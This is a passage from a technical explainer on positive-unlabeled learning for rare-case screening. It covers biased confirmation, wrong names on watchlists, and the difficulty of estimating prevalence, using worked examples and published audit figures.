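They tried four ways of measuring the difference on seven real datasets, with half of the positives labeled. The version they recommend, based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, wrongly rejected SCAR at most 5% of the time on every dataset. When the chance of a label depended moderately on one feature, the test detected the bias in 24% of trials on a breast cancer dataset, about 40% on two others and at least 87% on the remaining four. Doubling the strength of the dependence raised the lowest detection rate to 57%.

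The test needs the prevalence as an input, and Teisseyre and colleagues found that overstating it often led to false rejections, because non-cases entered the approximate set. In rare-case screening, the approximate set also inherits the bias of the naive model that picks it. If scores follow the bell curves from the first section and the naive model is otherwise ideal, about 1,440 of the top 1,600 unlabeled people (90%) would come from group A. The confirmed list has the same share, so comparing the two sets' group makeup would show no difference. About two thirds of those 1,600 people would also be non-cases, so the test might still reject SCAR, but for the wrong reason.

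Skipping the test and always using a SAR method also has drawbacks. Teisseyre and colleagues compared a typical SAR method with a typical SCAR method on seven datasets where SCAR held. The SAR method took 3 to 14 times as long, and it was less accurate on four of the datasets, including CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was 72%, against 81% for the SCAR method. They still consider missing a real bias potentially more serious than wrongly rejecting SCAR, because SAR methods remain valid when SCAR holds.

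### Weighting by propensity

If the propensities e(x) are known, each confirmed case can count as 1/e(x) cases. A confirmed case then counts as 2.8 cases in group A and 25 in group B, which brings the total in each group to 1,000. Bekker and colleagues build this into training with negative weights, so each confirmed case in B counts as 25 positives and minus 24 negatives. The 499,960 unlabeled people in B all count as negatives, and the 40 confirmed cases subtract 40 × 24 = 960 from that total, which leaves the correct number of non-cases, 499,000.

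With the right propensities, this weighting provably gives an unbiased estimate of the model's error. Underestimating a propensity tends to do more harm than overestimating it. If the developer put group B's propensity at 2% instead of the true 4%, its 40 confirmed cases would stand for 2,000 cases, 1,000 too many. At 8%, they would stand for 500, 500 too few. Large weights also make the model depend heavily on a few people, since one unusual confirmed case in group B counts as 25.

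Bekker and colleagues estimate unknown propensities by assuming that the propensities depend on only some of the features the classifier uses. If the group is the only feature that affects confirmation, SCAR holds within each group, and the developer can treat A and B as separate problems. Estimating the label frequency in each group still requires a further assumption. If confirmation depends on more features, each part of the population may have too few confirmed cases. Ten yes-or-no features would split the population into 1,024 parts, with less than one confirmed case in each on average.

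Their practical method, SAR-EM, avoids the split by fitting one model of risk and one of propensity in turn. It starts from a naive model, then uses the current risk p and propensity e to calculate each unlabeled person's probability of being a hidden case, p(1 − e)/(1 − pe). This is the weight from the previous section with e in place of c. SAR-EM then retrains both models with these probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the models converge.

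Bekker and colleagues tested SAR-EM on eight datasets where 11% to 55% of examples were positive. They added four artificial yes-or-no features that determined each positive's chance of being labeled, between 20% and 80%. By AUC, SAR-EM ranked significantly better than the naive method and two SCAR methods. The naive method sometimes beat the SCAR methods, which are designed to flag the right number of positives but can pick the wrong examples. SAR-EM also estimated the propensities with a mean squared error below 0.1 on all but one dataset. Bekker and colleagues call this very accurate, and the error was often near zero, but an error of 0.1 would mean a typical estimate is off by about 0.3. The test conditions were also favorable, because the researchers specified which features affected labeling.

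Gerych and colleagues object that SAR-EM can settle on a wrong answer that fits the data as well as the right one. They propose two assumptions, either of which leaves only one answer. One is that the features fully determine who is a case, so every risk is 0 or 1 and a case's naive score equals its propensity. This may suit photographs, where an object is either visible or not, but it would be strange for a screen expected to produce thousands of false alarms.

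Their other assumption is a strict form of the probabilistic gap, in which propensity equals a constant k times risk and some people are certain to be cases. The naive score is then k times the square of the risk, and the highest naive score equals k. If the highest score is 0.4, someone who scores 0.1 has a risk of √(0.1/0.4), or 50%. In the two-group example, the highest score is 0.36, from a certain case in group A. A certain case in group B scores 0.04, so this method would give that person a risk of only √(0.04/0.36), or 33%.

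In the experiments, error depended heavily on picking the right assumption. On Adult, a standard dataset, the certainty method produced a classifier with a 35% error rate when propensities were arbitrary and the classes were left unchanged. When propensity was proportional to risk and the classes overlapped, its error rate rose to 75%, compared with 25% for the proportional method. A developer with no confirmed negatives would find it hard to tell which situation applied.

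### Adding confidence scores

In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) criticize such methods for their strong assumptions and use extra information instead. For each confirmed case, the developer supplies a confidence, the probability that someone with those features is a case. It might come from several annotators' votes or a radiologist's rating. Dividing the confidence by the naive score gives 1/e(x), the weight the case needs. For a certain case in group B, this is 1/0.04, or 25. Because the method only ranks people, it doesn't need the prevalence or c, and the confidences only need to be in the right order.

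They tested it with 10% of positives labeled in a biased way and prevalences between 5% and 20%. The table gives average AUCs for their method, a method that maximizes AUC under SCAR, and the naive method:

| Dataset | With confidence | SCAR method | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.858 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.917 |
| SVHN | 0.667 | 0.670 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.864 | 0.862 | 0.801 |
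| Diabetes | 0.734 | 0.717 | 0.736 |
| Blood | 0.551 | 0.540 | 0.541 |
| CIFAR-10, human confidence | 0.599 | 0.581 | 0.478 |
| Fashion-MNIST, human confidence | 0.829 | 0.832 | 0.782 |

The new method usually performs best, but it never leads the SCAR method by more than 0.02, and on the diabetes data the naive method does just as well. In the first six rows, the confidences came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labeled examples, which a developer with only confirmed positives wouldn't have. On CIFAR-10, where people supplied the confidences, setting them all to 1 gave the same result. In security work, analysts' confidence might also reflect how closely they had watched someone, which would bring back the bias the method is meant to remove.

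### Splitting the confirmed cases into types

Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, deal with biased confirmation by clustering the confirmed cases into types, using the features that best distinguish them from the unlabeled pool. Their algorithm then estimates how many hidden cases of each type the pool contains and adds up the estimates. It assumes that SCAR holds within each type.

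The two-group example shows why this can work. The pool contains 640 hidden cases from group A and 960 from group B. A SCAR method assumes that hidden cases have the same group mix as confirmed cases, which are 90% A. Even if cases were perfectly distinguishable from non-cases, the 640 group A cases would limit its estimate to 640/0.9, or 711, hidden cases. Handling the groups separately gives the correct total of 1,600.

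In one experiment, Kumar and Lambert created 2,000 confirmed cases, split evenly among five types, and a pool of 6,000 in which the most common type of hidden case was 16 times as common as the rarest. They varied the share of cases in the pool from 1% to 50%, and PULSNAR was the only one of six methods whose estimates stayed close to the true share. On six real datasets with artificially biased labels, the methods that assume SCAR usually underestimated the share once it reached 15%. Below 10%, Kumar and Lambert's own SCAR method was still close, so the bias may matter less for the estimated total when cases are rare, though it would still distort the ranking.

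PULSNAR works only if every kind of hidden case resembles some confirmed cases. If investigators have never caught a certain type of fraudster, the algorithm has no cluster for that type and may underestimate the total. The user must also already know that SCAR fails, because the procedure always finds at least two clusters.

### When cases change their behavior

Offenders can also make the list of confirmed cases out of date. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, and fraudsters may drop a scheme once investigators recognize it. The confirmed cases then differ from future ones, even if investigators randomly chose which cases to confirm.

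*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) showed that a developer can train a model even when the cases change, if the non-cases stay the same. The developer needs confirmed cases from the old period and an unlabeled sample from each period. A first model, trained on the old data, weights each person in the old unlabeled sample by the probability of being a non-case, and the weighted sample replaces the missing labeled non-cases. A second model then learns to identify the new cases by comparing the new unlabeled sample with the weighted one.

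This can work even when old and new cases have nothing in common. In one test on CIFAR-10, the confirmed positives were cats and dogs, the new positives were airplanes and cars, and the negatives were deer and horses. An ordinary PU method had an error rate of 47.5%, barely better than guessing. The new methods had error rates of 11% to 15%, and a model given true labels had 7.7%. When the positives hadn't changed, the new methods did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with error rates of 14% to 16% compared with 12%.

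Real spam was much harder to classify. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained on email from 2005 and tested on email from 2007, when the legitimate messages had also changed. Their methods had error rates of 25% to 33%, compared with 35% to 41% for the older methods and 0.6% for a model with true labels for the new email. Adapting without new labels was better than not adapting, but labeling some new messages would have worked far better.

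These methods need the prevalence in both periods. Half of the test messages were spam, but at a prevalence of 0.2%, the assumption that non-cases stay the same becomes very hard to meet. If only 1% of the non-cases in the invented population took up a new habit, such as using a new payment app, that would be 9,980 people, about five times the number of true cases. The second model could easily treat their habit as the new behavior of the cases.

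## Wrong names among the confirmed cases

The methods so far assume that everyone on the confirmed list is a case, and medical examples make this assumption easy to accept. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024), for instance, says that when a disease is underdiagnosed, the group of diagnosed patients "can generally be seen as pure". Liu and colleagues also assume that only the supposedly healthy controls are contaminated. This assumption is harder to make about a list of suspects, because suspicion is often enough to put someone on it.

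Suppose 80 of the 400 confirmed names in the invented population are wrong, so the purity of the list (β) is 80%. The authorities have found only 320 of the 2,000 true cases, and the label frequency is 16% instead of 20%. The developer sees 400 names either way and can't tell whether the list contains errors.

### Correcting for a known purity

A developer usually measures recall as the share of confirmed names that the model flags. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, worked out how wrong names distort this figure. Both the list and the population are mixtures of cases and non-cases, which gives two equations:

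measured recall = β × true recall + (1 − β) × false positive rate

flag rate (q) = α × true recall + (1 − α) × false positive rate

Solving them gives the corrections:

true recall = [(1 − α) × measured recall − (1 − β) × q] / (β − α)

false positive rate = [β × q − α × measured recall] / (β − α)

Suppose the model flags 320 of the 400 names, for a measured recall of 80%, with a flag rate of 1% and a prevalence of 0.2%. The true recall is then (0.998 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.01) / 0.798, or 99.8%, and the false positive rate is 0.80%. The true recall is so high because, at that false positive rate, the model would flag only about one of the 80 wrong names, so nearly all of the 320 names it flags must be among the list's 320 true cases.

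The same reasoning applies to the AUC:

true AUC = [measured AUC − (1 − (β − α)) / 2] / (β − α)

With 80% purity, a model with a true AUC of 0.99 would have a measured AUC of only about 0.89.

Jain and colleagues tested the corrections on twelve standard datasets, with lists that were 100%, 95% or 75% pure. The uncorrected AUC was consistently too low, and the error grew as they added wrong labels. Correcting it with the true prevalence and purity worked very well. Using estimates of both also generally worked well, but not on every dataset. On a bank marketing dataset with a clean list, the uncorrected AUC was off by 0.042 on average. Correcting it with the true values reduced this error to 0.007, but using estimates increased it to about 0.09 or 0.12, depending on the version of the correction.

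### When wrong names resemble true cases

The correction assumes that the model flags wrong names as rarely as it flags any other non-case. Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, state the underlying premise that non-cases on the list have the same mix of features as non-cases off it. This premise might be roughly true for one of their examples, a laboratory technique that sometimes misidentifies protein fragments. It was true by design in their 2017 tests, because they picked the wrong labels at random.

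An agency doesn't pick innocent people at random. It usually lists them because something about them resembles a true case, and the model may react to the same thing. In each row of this table, the model flags 320 of the 400 names, so the measured recall is always 80%:

| Share of wrong names flagged | Wrong names flagged (of 80) | True cases flagged (of 320) | True recall on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
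| 0.8%, like other non-cases | About 1 | About 319 | 99.8% |
| 40% | 32 | 288 | 90% |
| 80%, like true cases | 64 | 256 | 80% |
| 100% | 80 | 240 | 75% |

The formula gives 99.8% in every row. If the model flags wrong names more often than true cases, as in the last row, even the uncorrected figure is too high.

Wrong names of this kind also damage training. Suppose the 80 wrong names belong to aid workers who visit the same districts as militants, and the population contains 4,000 such workers. They make up 20% of the list but only 0.4% of the population, so the model learns that they are 50 times as likely as the average person to be on the list. If it flags 80% of them, that's 3,200 innocent people, or about a third of its 10,000 flags.

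Testing on names kept out of training won't reveal the problem if those names come from the same list. A model that flags 80% of the true cases and 80% of the listed aid workers has a measured recall of 80%. A better model that flags as many true cases but no aid workers has a measured recall of only 64% (256 of 400), so a developer choosing by measured recall would pick the worse model.

Wrong names do much less harm when they are chosen at random. If a pattern occurs in 90% of cases and 1% of non-cases, it would still occur in about 72% of the people on a list where 80% are true cases.

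The correction can give impossible values. If the purity is 80%, a measured recall of 90% becomes 112%, and a measured AUC of 0.95 becomes 1.06. Jain and colleagues point out that an AUC outside the possible range may mean that the assumptions don't hold. A plausible result doesn't show that the assumptions are right, though, since even the model that flags aid workers gets a plausible corrected recall of 99.8%.

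### How wrong names get onto a list

Mistaken identity is the kind of error most likely to be close to random. *Terrorist Watchlist*, a 2025 review by the US Government Accountability Office, mentions innocent travelers whose identifying details ended up in a suspect's record. The FBI-run center that maintains the watchlist took calls about more than 99,000 possible matches between December 2003 and May 2007. In 43% of them, the person stopped was not the person on the list, according to a 2007 audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Those people weren't on the watchlist, but a developer who linked its names to phone or travel records could make similar mistakes and train the model on a stranger's behavior. Even mistaken identity isn't fully random, since people with similar names often share a language or country of origin.

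Wrong names added on weak evidence look more like true cases. According to GAO, most categories on the watchlist require only reasonable suspicion. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009) describes an even looser route. An FBI official estimated that the bureau's fingerprint division had nominated about 50,000 people detained by the military in Afghanistan and Iraq. The division forwarded the military's judgments without reviewing each one, and many of its nominations included little or no information about a link to terrorism.

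When there is evidence, it often consists of contacts or journeys, which a model may also use as features. This overlap can occur outside security work too. An honest claimant with chaotic paperwork can look like a fraudster, and a patient whose record contains a suspected diagnosis that tests later ruled out will often have the symptoms of that disease. If investigators also treat a model's flag as evidence, some of the model's mistakes will become confirmed cases in the next round of training.

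A definition can also be too wide for the model's purpose. Everyone on the list may then fit the official definition, so checking each person against it would find no errors. The American watchlist has a category for people who don't meet the reasonable suspicion standard but have links to known or suspected terrorists. Giaritelli (2026), in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, reported that border officials were on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists that year, a sixteenfold increase due to the designation of drug cartels as terrorist organizations. These labels may be correct for an agency looking for cartel members, but many would be wrong for one trying to find people planning attacks on aircraft. Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza, raised a similar problem because its training data used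 a wide definition of "operative".

### What audits of the American watchlist found

The Inspector General's audits and the GAO review checked different parts of the watchlist in different ways:

| What was checked | Result |
|---|---|
| 105 records that had passed routine quality checks (2007 audit) | 38% still had errors or inconsistencies |
| All 71,872 records on the No Fly list (review by the watchlist center, 2006–2007) | 34,230 records stayed on the list |
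| Records behind 388 closed complaints (2005–2007) | 45% needed changes or deletion |
| 101 people listed by three FBI field offices without a current terrorism case designation (2009 audit) | The FBI removed 59 |
| 39 records from FBI headquarters without such a designation (2009 audit) | 31 were closed cases or had no explanation |
| 85 closed terrorism cases at the same field offices (2009 audit) | 7 people were still listed against FBI policy |
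| 289 watchlist-related inquiries from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents (2021–2023) | 88 people removed, 21 mistaken for someone listed, 9 moved to a less restrictive category |

These figures don't measure the purity of the list. Most of the errors in the 105 records were details that didn't match between databases, which doesn't show that the agency had listed the wrong person. Complaints come from people who have had trouble, and most listed people don't know they are on the list. Of the 268 complainants in the GAO figures who were actually on the list, 33% were removed, but the share among people who never complained could be much higher or lower.

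The 2009 audit comes closest to an estimate. The auditors obtained a list of 68,669 identities that came from the FBI, excluding those from its fingerprint division, and found that 35% lacked a current terrorism case designation. The 101 people and 39 headquarters records came from that 35%. If the FBI had no justification for 59 in every 101 of this group, it had none for about 20% of all the identities. The headquarters rate would give 28%. These are rough calculations from small samples, and they assume that the FBI had justification for all the other identities.

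A person listed without justification may still be a true case. The FBI removed the 59 people because their cases had closed or because it couldn't justify keeping them. They had stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed, and two were dead. If any were true cases, their old records could still be useful for training. Listings the auditors accepted may also include innocent people, because the auditors counted an open investigation as a good reason to list someone.

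The audits also found that names were missing from the list, so it had both kinds of contamination. In 32 of 216 terrorism investigations, the FBI had failed to nominate one or more subjects, although its policy required it to.

These figures are old, and the FBI has since changed its procedures. By 2014 the Inspector General had found considerable progress in accuracy and timeliness, according to Government Executive's *The FBI Has Built a Better Terrorist Watchlist* (2014). In 2025 GAO still had 24 recommendations for seven agencies.

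### Checking and correcting the list

The most direct remedy is for investigators to re-examine the cases of a random sample of people on the list. Suppose they take 100 of the 400 names, without seeing the model's scores, and find that 20 are wrong. The estimated purity is 80%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the developer has kept these names out of training, the sample also shows how often the model flags true cases and wrong names. If the model flags 64 of the 80 true cases and 16 of the 20 wrong names, its recall on listed true cases is about 80%, and the developer doesn't need the correction formula or its premise. Applying that figure to hidden cases still requires the SCAR assumption.

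Having reviewers recheck the names only works if they can find out the truth and use the definition the developer needs. More than half of the No Fly records left the list after officials reviewed them under new guidance on the criteria. In the auditors' breakdown, most of the removed records moved to a list of people who get extra screening at airports, and only 5,086 belonged to people who needed to be on neither list. Reviewers may also just repeat the original judgment. The 2007 auditors watched analysts check records and saw that some read all the supporting documents while others relied on summaries.

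Confidence weights let a developer keep doubtful names but count them less. Someone with a 50% chance of being a true case counts as half a case and half a non-case, as in Elkan and Noto's weighting of unlabeled people. This assumes the weights are accurate probabilities. Analysts suspicious of certain journeys might give the aid workers high weights, and the model would again learn to flag them. A re-adjudicated sample could reveal this error.

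Noise-tolerant learning is meant to work without new investigations. The 2016 method by Jain and colleagues starts with a naive model and treats its scores on the list and in the unlabeled pool as two mixtures of the same groups, cases and non-cases. It estimates the share of cases on the list (the purity) and in the pool (the prevalence), then uses both to convert the naive scores into probabilities of being a case.

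Many combinations of purity and prevalence can fit the same data, so the method selects the one that makes cases and non-cases as different as possible. It also assumes that wrong names look like other non-cases. The aid workers on the list break that assumption because they are far more common there than in the pool. The method would tend to treat them as another type of case and could produce a purity estimate close to 100%.

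## Why prevalence cannot be read from the data alone

Re-examining the names on a list shows how many of them are right, but not how many cases the list has missed. Suppose all 400 confirmed names in the invented population are right and SCAR holds. The list still fits very different numbers of true cases. In each row of this table, the model flags 10,000 people and catches 80% of cases:

| True cases | Prevalence | Share of cases confirmed | Cases among the flagged | Precision |
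|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 80% | 400 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 20% | 1,600 | 16% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 8% | 4,000 | 40% |

The developer sees the same 400 names and the same 10,000 flags in every row.

### What the features can rule out

The developer also has everyone's features, which do rule out some values of the prevalence. Suppose 10% of the confirmed cases share a certain pattern of phone use, and 1,000 people in the whole population have it. Under SCAR, 10% of all cases also have the pattern. There can be at most 10,000 cases, because 10% of any larger number would exceed 1,000, so the prevalence is at most 1%. A pattern that is equally common among confirmed cases but rarer in the population would reduce this maximum.

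The features provide no such limit from below. Take 1,000 of the 1,600 hidden cases at random and call them non-cases. Nobody's features have changed and neither has the list, so a population with 1,000 cases fits the data exactly as well as one with 2,000. The only difference is that some of the non-cases now look just like cases. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, give the general version of this argument. For any amount d smaller than the prevalence α:

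population = α × cases + (1 − α) × non-cases = (α − d) × cases + (1 − α + d) × new non-cases

The new group of non-cases consists of the old non-cases plus the reclassified cases. A developer can't rule out this grouping without confirmed non-cases to compare it with. The only lower limit on prevalence comes from the count of confirmed cases, which make up 0.04% of the invented population.

Jain, White and colleagues (2016), in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions*, proved that the prevalences that fit the features form an unbroken range from zero up to a maximum. By Bayes' theorem, this maximum depends on how suspicious the most suspicious people are:

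maximum = true prevalence / highest probability of being a case

If some people are certain to be cases, the maximum prevalence consistent with the data equals the true prevalence. If even the people who look most like cases have only a 50% chance of being cases, the maximum in the invented population is 0.4%, twice the true prevalence. With enough data, a developer can estimate the maximum but can't tell which of these situations applies.

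If the list contains wrong names, the limit also depends on the list's purity. In their work on noisy labels, Jain and colleagues proved that the limit is proportional to purity, so a limit of 0.25% for a pure list would fall to 0.2% for a list that is 80% pure.

### Conditions that would settle the question

Researchers get a single estimate by assuming that the true prevalence is the highest value consistent with the data. Several conditions would justify this assumption, and Bekker and Davis rank them from strongest to weakest.

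The strongest assumption, one of two that Gerych and colleagues proposed, is that the classes are separable, meaning that the features fully distinguish cases from non-cases. The hidden cases are then the unlabeled people who look like confirmed ones, and the developer can count them. This assumption is not credible for terrorism, because a militant's brother or a local reporter may travel and phone much as a militant does. Fraud depends on intent, so a lie and an honest mistake can produce identical claims. Doctors define some diseases by a test result, and records containing that result would separate the classes but would also make a model unnecessary.

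A weaker condition is that the data contain a purely positive region, meaning a recognizable group in which everyone is a case. Many cases outside that group may still look like non-cases. The share of people in the group who are confirmed equals the label frequency, and the prevalence follows from it. Patients with blood sugar far above the diagnostic threshold for diabetes might come close to being such a group. So might bills for treatment dated after the patient's death, although a mistyped date would look the same. It is hard to think of a pattern of travel or phone use that only militants have.

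Irreducibility, the weakest of these conditions, requires that the distribution of non-cases not be a mixture that includes the distribution of cases. There must be groups, however small, in which the share of cases gets arbitrarily close to 100%, though no group has to reach it. The condition fails if non-cases make up at least some minimum share of every group that contains cases. It is most plausible for diseases whose records include informative tests, and perhaps for blatant fraud. It is doubtful for terrorism, since phone and travel records show contact and movement but not purpose. Even where irreducibility holds, it may not help much in practice. Garg and colleagues cite a proof that estimates can then approach the truth arbitrarily slowly as the data grow, whereas a region containing only cases guarantees a reasonable rate.

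The members of a pure group are also the most obvious cases, which investigators usually find first, and this violates SCAR. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 cases file impossible bills and investigators have confirmed 80 of them, along with 320 of the other 1,900 cases. A developer who correctly identifies the 100 as a pure group would conclude that the label frequency is 80% and the prevalence 0.05%. Without SCAR, the supposed maximum prevalence can therefore be well below the true prevalence.

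### Elkan and Noto's average score

The simplest estimator uses the naive model, which predicts who is on the confirmed list. Elkan and Noto average this model's scores on confirmed cases kept out of training and use the result as the label frequency, c. They then divide the labeled share of the population by c to get the prevalence.

A naive score equals c times the probability that a person with the same features is a case, so anyone whose features make them certain to be a case should score exactly c. Elkan and Noto's proof sets that probability to 1 for every confirmed case because each is known to be a case, but a confirmed case may share the same features with many non-cases. The average score among confirmed cases is therefore c times their average probability.

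If that average is 0.3 in the invented population, the estimator returns 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for c. The estimated prevalence is then 0.04% / 0.06, or 0.67%, more than three times the true value. The estimate is still too high with a very good model. With the bell curves from the first section, where the AUC is 0.99, the average probability is about 0.4 and the estimated prevalence is about 0.5%.

Elkan and Noto also considered using the highest score instead of the average. That needs only one person who is certain to be a case, a much weaker requirement. They preferred the average because the highest score depends on a single example and so varies more from sample to sample.

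### Kernel mean embedding and AlphaMax

Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, search for the maximum directly, without training a naive model. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a candidate prevalence, such as 2%.
2. Subtract that share of the confirmed cases' feature distribution from the population's, and rescale the remainder. If the candidate is right, this leaves the distribution of the non-cases.
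3. Measure how far the remainder is from any possible distribution.
4. Repeat with other candidates, and return the one at which this distance starts to rise steeply.

With the phone pattern above, a candidate prevalence of 2% would mean 20,000 cases, of whom 2,000 would have the pattern. Only 1,000 people have it, so the subtraction would leave −1,000 non-cases with the pattern. The kernel is a formula for the similarity between two people. The method uses it to represent each distribution as an average point in an abstract space and measure distances between these points, without estimating full distributions over many features.

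Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that the estimate converges on the true proportion if a purely positive region exists. However, their algorithm was not designed for rare cases. It searches by repeated halving until it reaches a fixed tolerance, and with the published settings it can't return a prevalence below about 3.4%. A developer could tighten the tolerance, but Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that if it is too small, numerical errors will obscure the slope. The method also compares every pair of people, so a population of a million requires a trillion comparisons. Their largest tests used 3,200 examples, and a random sample of that size from the invented population would contain about six cases.

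AlphaMax, the method that Jain and colleagues developed from their proof, replaces the distance with a likelihood. It uses a naive model to reduce each person's features to one score. For each candidate prevalence, it finds the best split of the population into cases and non-cases and calculates how well that split fits the data. The likelihood should stay flat up to the highest prevalence consistent with the data and then fall. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes the estimate as the value just before the steep drop.

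Jain and colleagues suggest inspecting the curve as well as using the automatic estimate, because the curve's shape shows how reliable the estimate is. But their example grid of candidates runs from 1% to 99%, which excludes a prevalence of 0.2%. A finer grid might not be enough, because they sometimes found numerical problems as the candidate approached zero, and the lowest proportion in their synthetic tests was 5%.

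### Best-bin estimation

Best-bin estimation needs only two counts. The developer picks a cut-off score and divides the share of the population above it by the share of held-out confirmed cases above it. For the invented model, that is 1% / 80%, or 1.25%. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), which uses the method to estimate prevalence in medical data, expands the ratio to show where the excess comes from:

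ratio = α + (1 − α) × false positive rate / recall

In the invented population, the ratio is 0.2% + 1.05%, where the second term is the bias from non-cases that score above the cut-off. This bias disappears if the cut-off is so high that only cases score above it, but then few confirmed cases are left to count and the ratio becomes noisy. Garg and colleagues balance bias against noise by choosing the cut-off that minimizes the ratio plus a margin for sampling error.

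With 400 confirmed cases, that margin is much larger than the prevalence. If scores follow the bell curves and all 400 are available for the estimate, the rule picks a cut-off that catches about 82% of cases, and the estimated prevalence is about 1.4%. The developer could at least tell that this is too high, because at 80% recall it would mean that the model's 10,000 flags included more than 11,000 cases.

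A much higher cut-off that catches only 10% of cases would give a ratio of almost exactly 0.2%. But this works only because, under the bell curves, about three of the 998,000 non-cases score above that cut-off, compared with 200 cases. If 200 unusual non-cases scored that high, the ratio would be 0.4%. The developer can't check how many do without investigating the people at the top of the list.

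### Published errors

The table gives average errors, in percentage points, from three comparisons. Zeiberg, Jain and Radivojac (2020), in *Fast Nonparametric Estimation of Class Proportions in the Positive-Unlabeled Classification Setting*, averaged over forty datasets. The other two columns show the range across datasets, and for Garg and colleagues also across types of model:

| Estimator | Zeiberg and colleagues | Ramaswamy and colleagues, 3,200 examples | Garg and colleagues |
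|---|---|---|---|
| Elkan and Noto | 15 | 2.5 to 12.9 | 2.8 to 37.2 |
| Kernel mean embedding | 13 | 1.2 to 6.7 | 2.2 to 33.1 |
| AlphaMax | 17 | 2.0 to 16.6 | 7.0 to 30.0 |
| Best-bin | Not tested | Not tested | 1.1 to 17.7 |

Some of the figures in the last column look better than they would in practice, because Garg and colleagues used true labels to decide when to stop training the models behind every estimator except kernel mean embedding. They also tested a method that alternates between estimating the proportion and retraining the model without the unlabeled examples most likely to be positive. It reduced the error to 0.3 points for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, but the error was still 22.5 points for a simple network on photographs.

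Zeiberg and colleagues developed a method that had the lowest average error in their comparison, 10 percentage points. It repeatedly draws a confirmed case, removes the most similar unlabeled example and records the distance between them. The distances should rise sharply once the hidden cases run out, and a neural network estimates the prevalence from the shape of that curve. The network receives 100 points from the curve, so at a prevalence of 0.2% the sharp rise would come before the second point.

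Half of the unlabeled examples in Garg and colleagues' tests were positive. The errors may well be smaller in percentage points when cases are rare, but they would have to be far smaller. An estimate one point too high would turn a prevalence of 0.2% into 1.2%, or 12,000 cases instead of 2,000, and the developer would calculate a precision of 96% instead of 16%. In Zeiberg and colleagues' comparison, the lowest average error for any method on any single dataset was 0.2 points, which equals the entire prevalence in the invented population.

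### Random audits

The alternative is to measure prevalence with a random audit. Investigators draw people at random from the whole population, determine whether each one is a case, and take the share of cases as the estimate. This doesn't require SCAR or a pure group, and a poor model can't distort it.

The difficulty is the sample size. For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, investigators need about

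n = 1.96² × α(1 − α) / m²

Measuring a prevalence of 0.2% to within 0.05 percentage points requires a sample of about 31,000 people, three times as many as the model flags. That sample would contain about 61 cases. A sample of 1,000 would contain two cases on average, and about one in seven samples of that size would contain none.

An audit also requires investigators to reach everyone they sample and establish each person's true status. For diabetes, this may mean persuading people to attend a blood test. If half of the cases refuse and nearly everyone else takes part, the estimate will be about half the true value. Some tax and benefit agencies audit people at random, but thoroughly investigating 31,000 people for terrorism, nearly all of them innocent, would be extremely intrusive. It might also be inconclusive, because finding no evidence against someone doesn't show that the person isn't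 a militant.

A stratified audit can reduce the number of people who need to be checked. Investigators split the population by score, draw people at random within each part, and weight the results by the size of the part. In the invented population, 16% of flagged people are cases, compared with 0.04% of the rest. A sample of about 1,300 flagged and 7,200 unflagged people would give the same nominal margin of error as the sample of 31,000. The estimate stays unbiased even if the model is bad, but a bad model reduces the required sample size only slightly.

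But those 7,200 unflagged people would include only about three cases, each representing about 137 cases in the population. One case more or fewer would noticeably change the estimate, so the usual formula for the margin of error is only a rough guide. Investigators also have to guess the share of cases in each part before choosing efficient sample sizes.

### Surveys with imperfect tests

Health researchers often estimate prevalence by giving a random sample of people a cheap test. The test makes mistakes, and when cases are rare, false positives can outnumber true ones. The standard remedy is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

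prevalence = (share testing positive − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

If a test has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the prevalence is 0.2%, about 1.18% of people test positive, which is about six times the true share of cases. Correcting for the test's errors gives (1.18% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 0.2%.

This correction depends on knowing the false positive rate very accurately. If the rate is really 1.1% and the researchers use 1%, their estimate becomes 0.31%. If it is really 0.8%, the estimate falls slightly below zero. Measuring a 1% false positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 confirmed non-cases, more people than the random audit needed. At a prevalence of 10%, the same 0.1-point mistake would only raise the estimate to 10.1%, so the correction suits common diseases much better. For rare ones, researchers do better to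 use a far more accurate method to retest everyone who tests positive.

(Best-bin estimation is the same formula with the false positive rate set to zero.)

The correction also assumes that the test performs as it did when researchers validated it. A test validated on severely ill hospital patients may miss more cases in a general survey, where some cases are mild. When the test is a questionnaire about fraud or militancy, guilty people have good reason to lie, and researchers have no reliable way to find out how many do.

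### Overlapping lists

Capture-recapture doesn't require a random sample. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. The equivalent for a screening program is two lists of cases from separate sources. Suppose a second agency has its own list of 300 cases, and 60 of them are among the 400 confirmed cases. The first list has therefore found 20% of the second agency's cases. If it has found the same share of all cases, the total is 400 / 0.2, or 2,000. In general:

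estimated cases = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) / number on both

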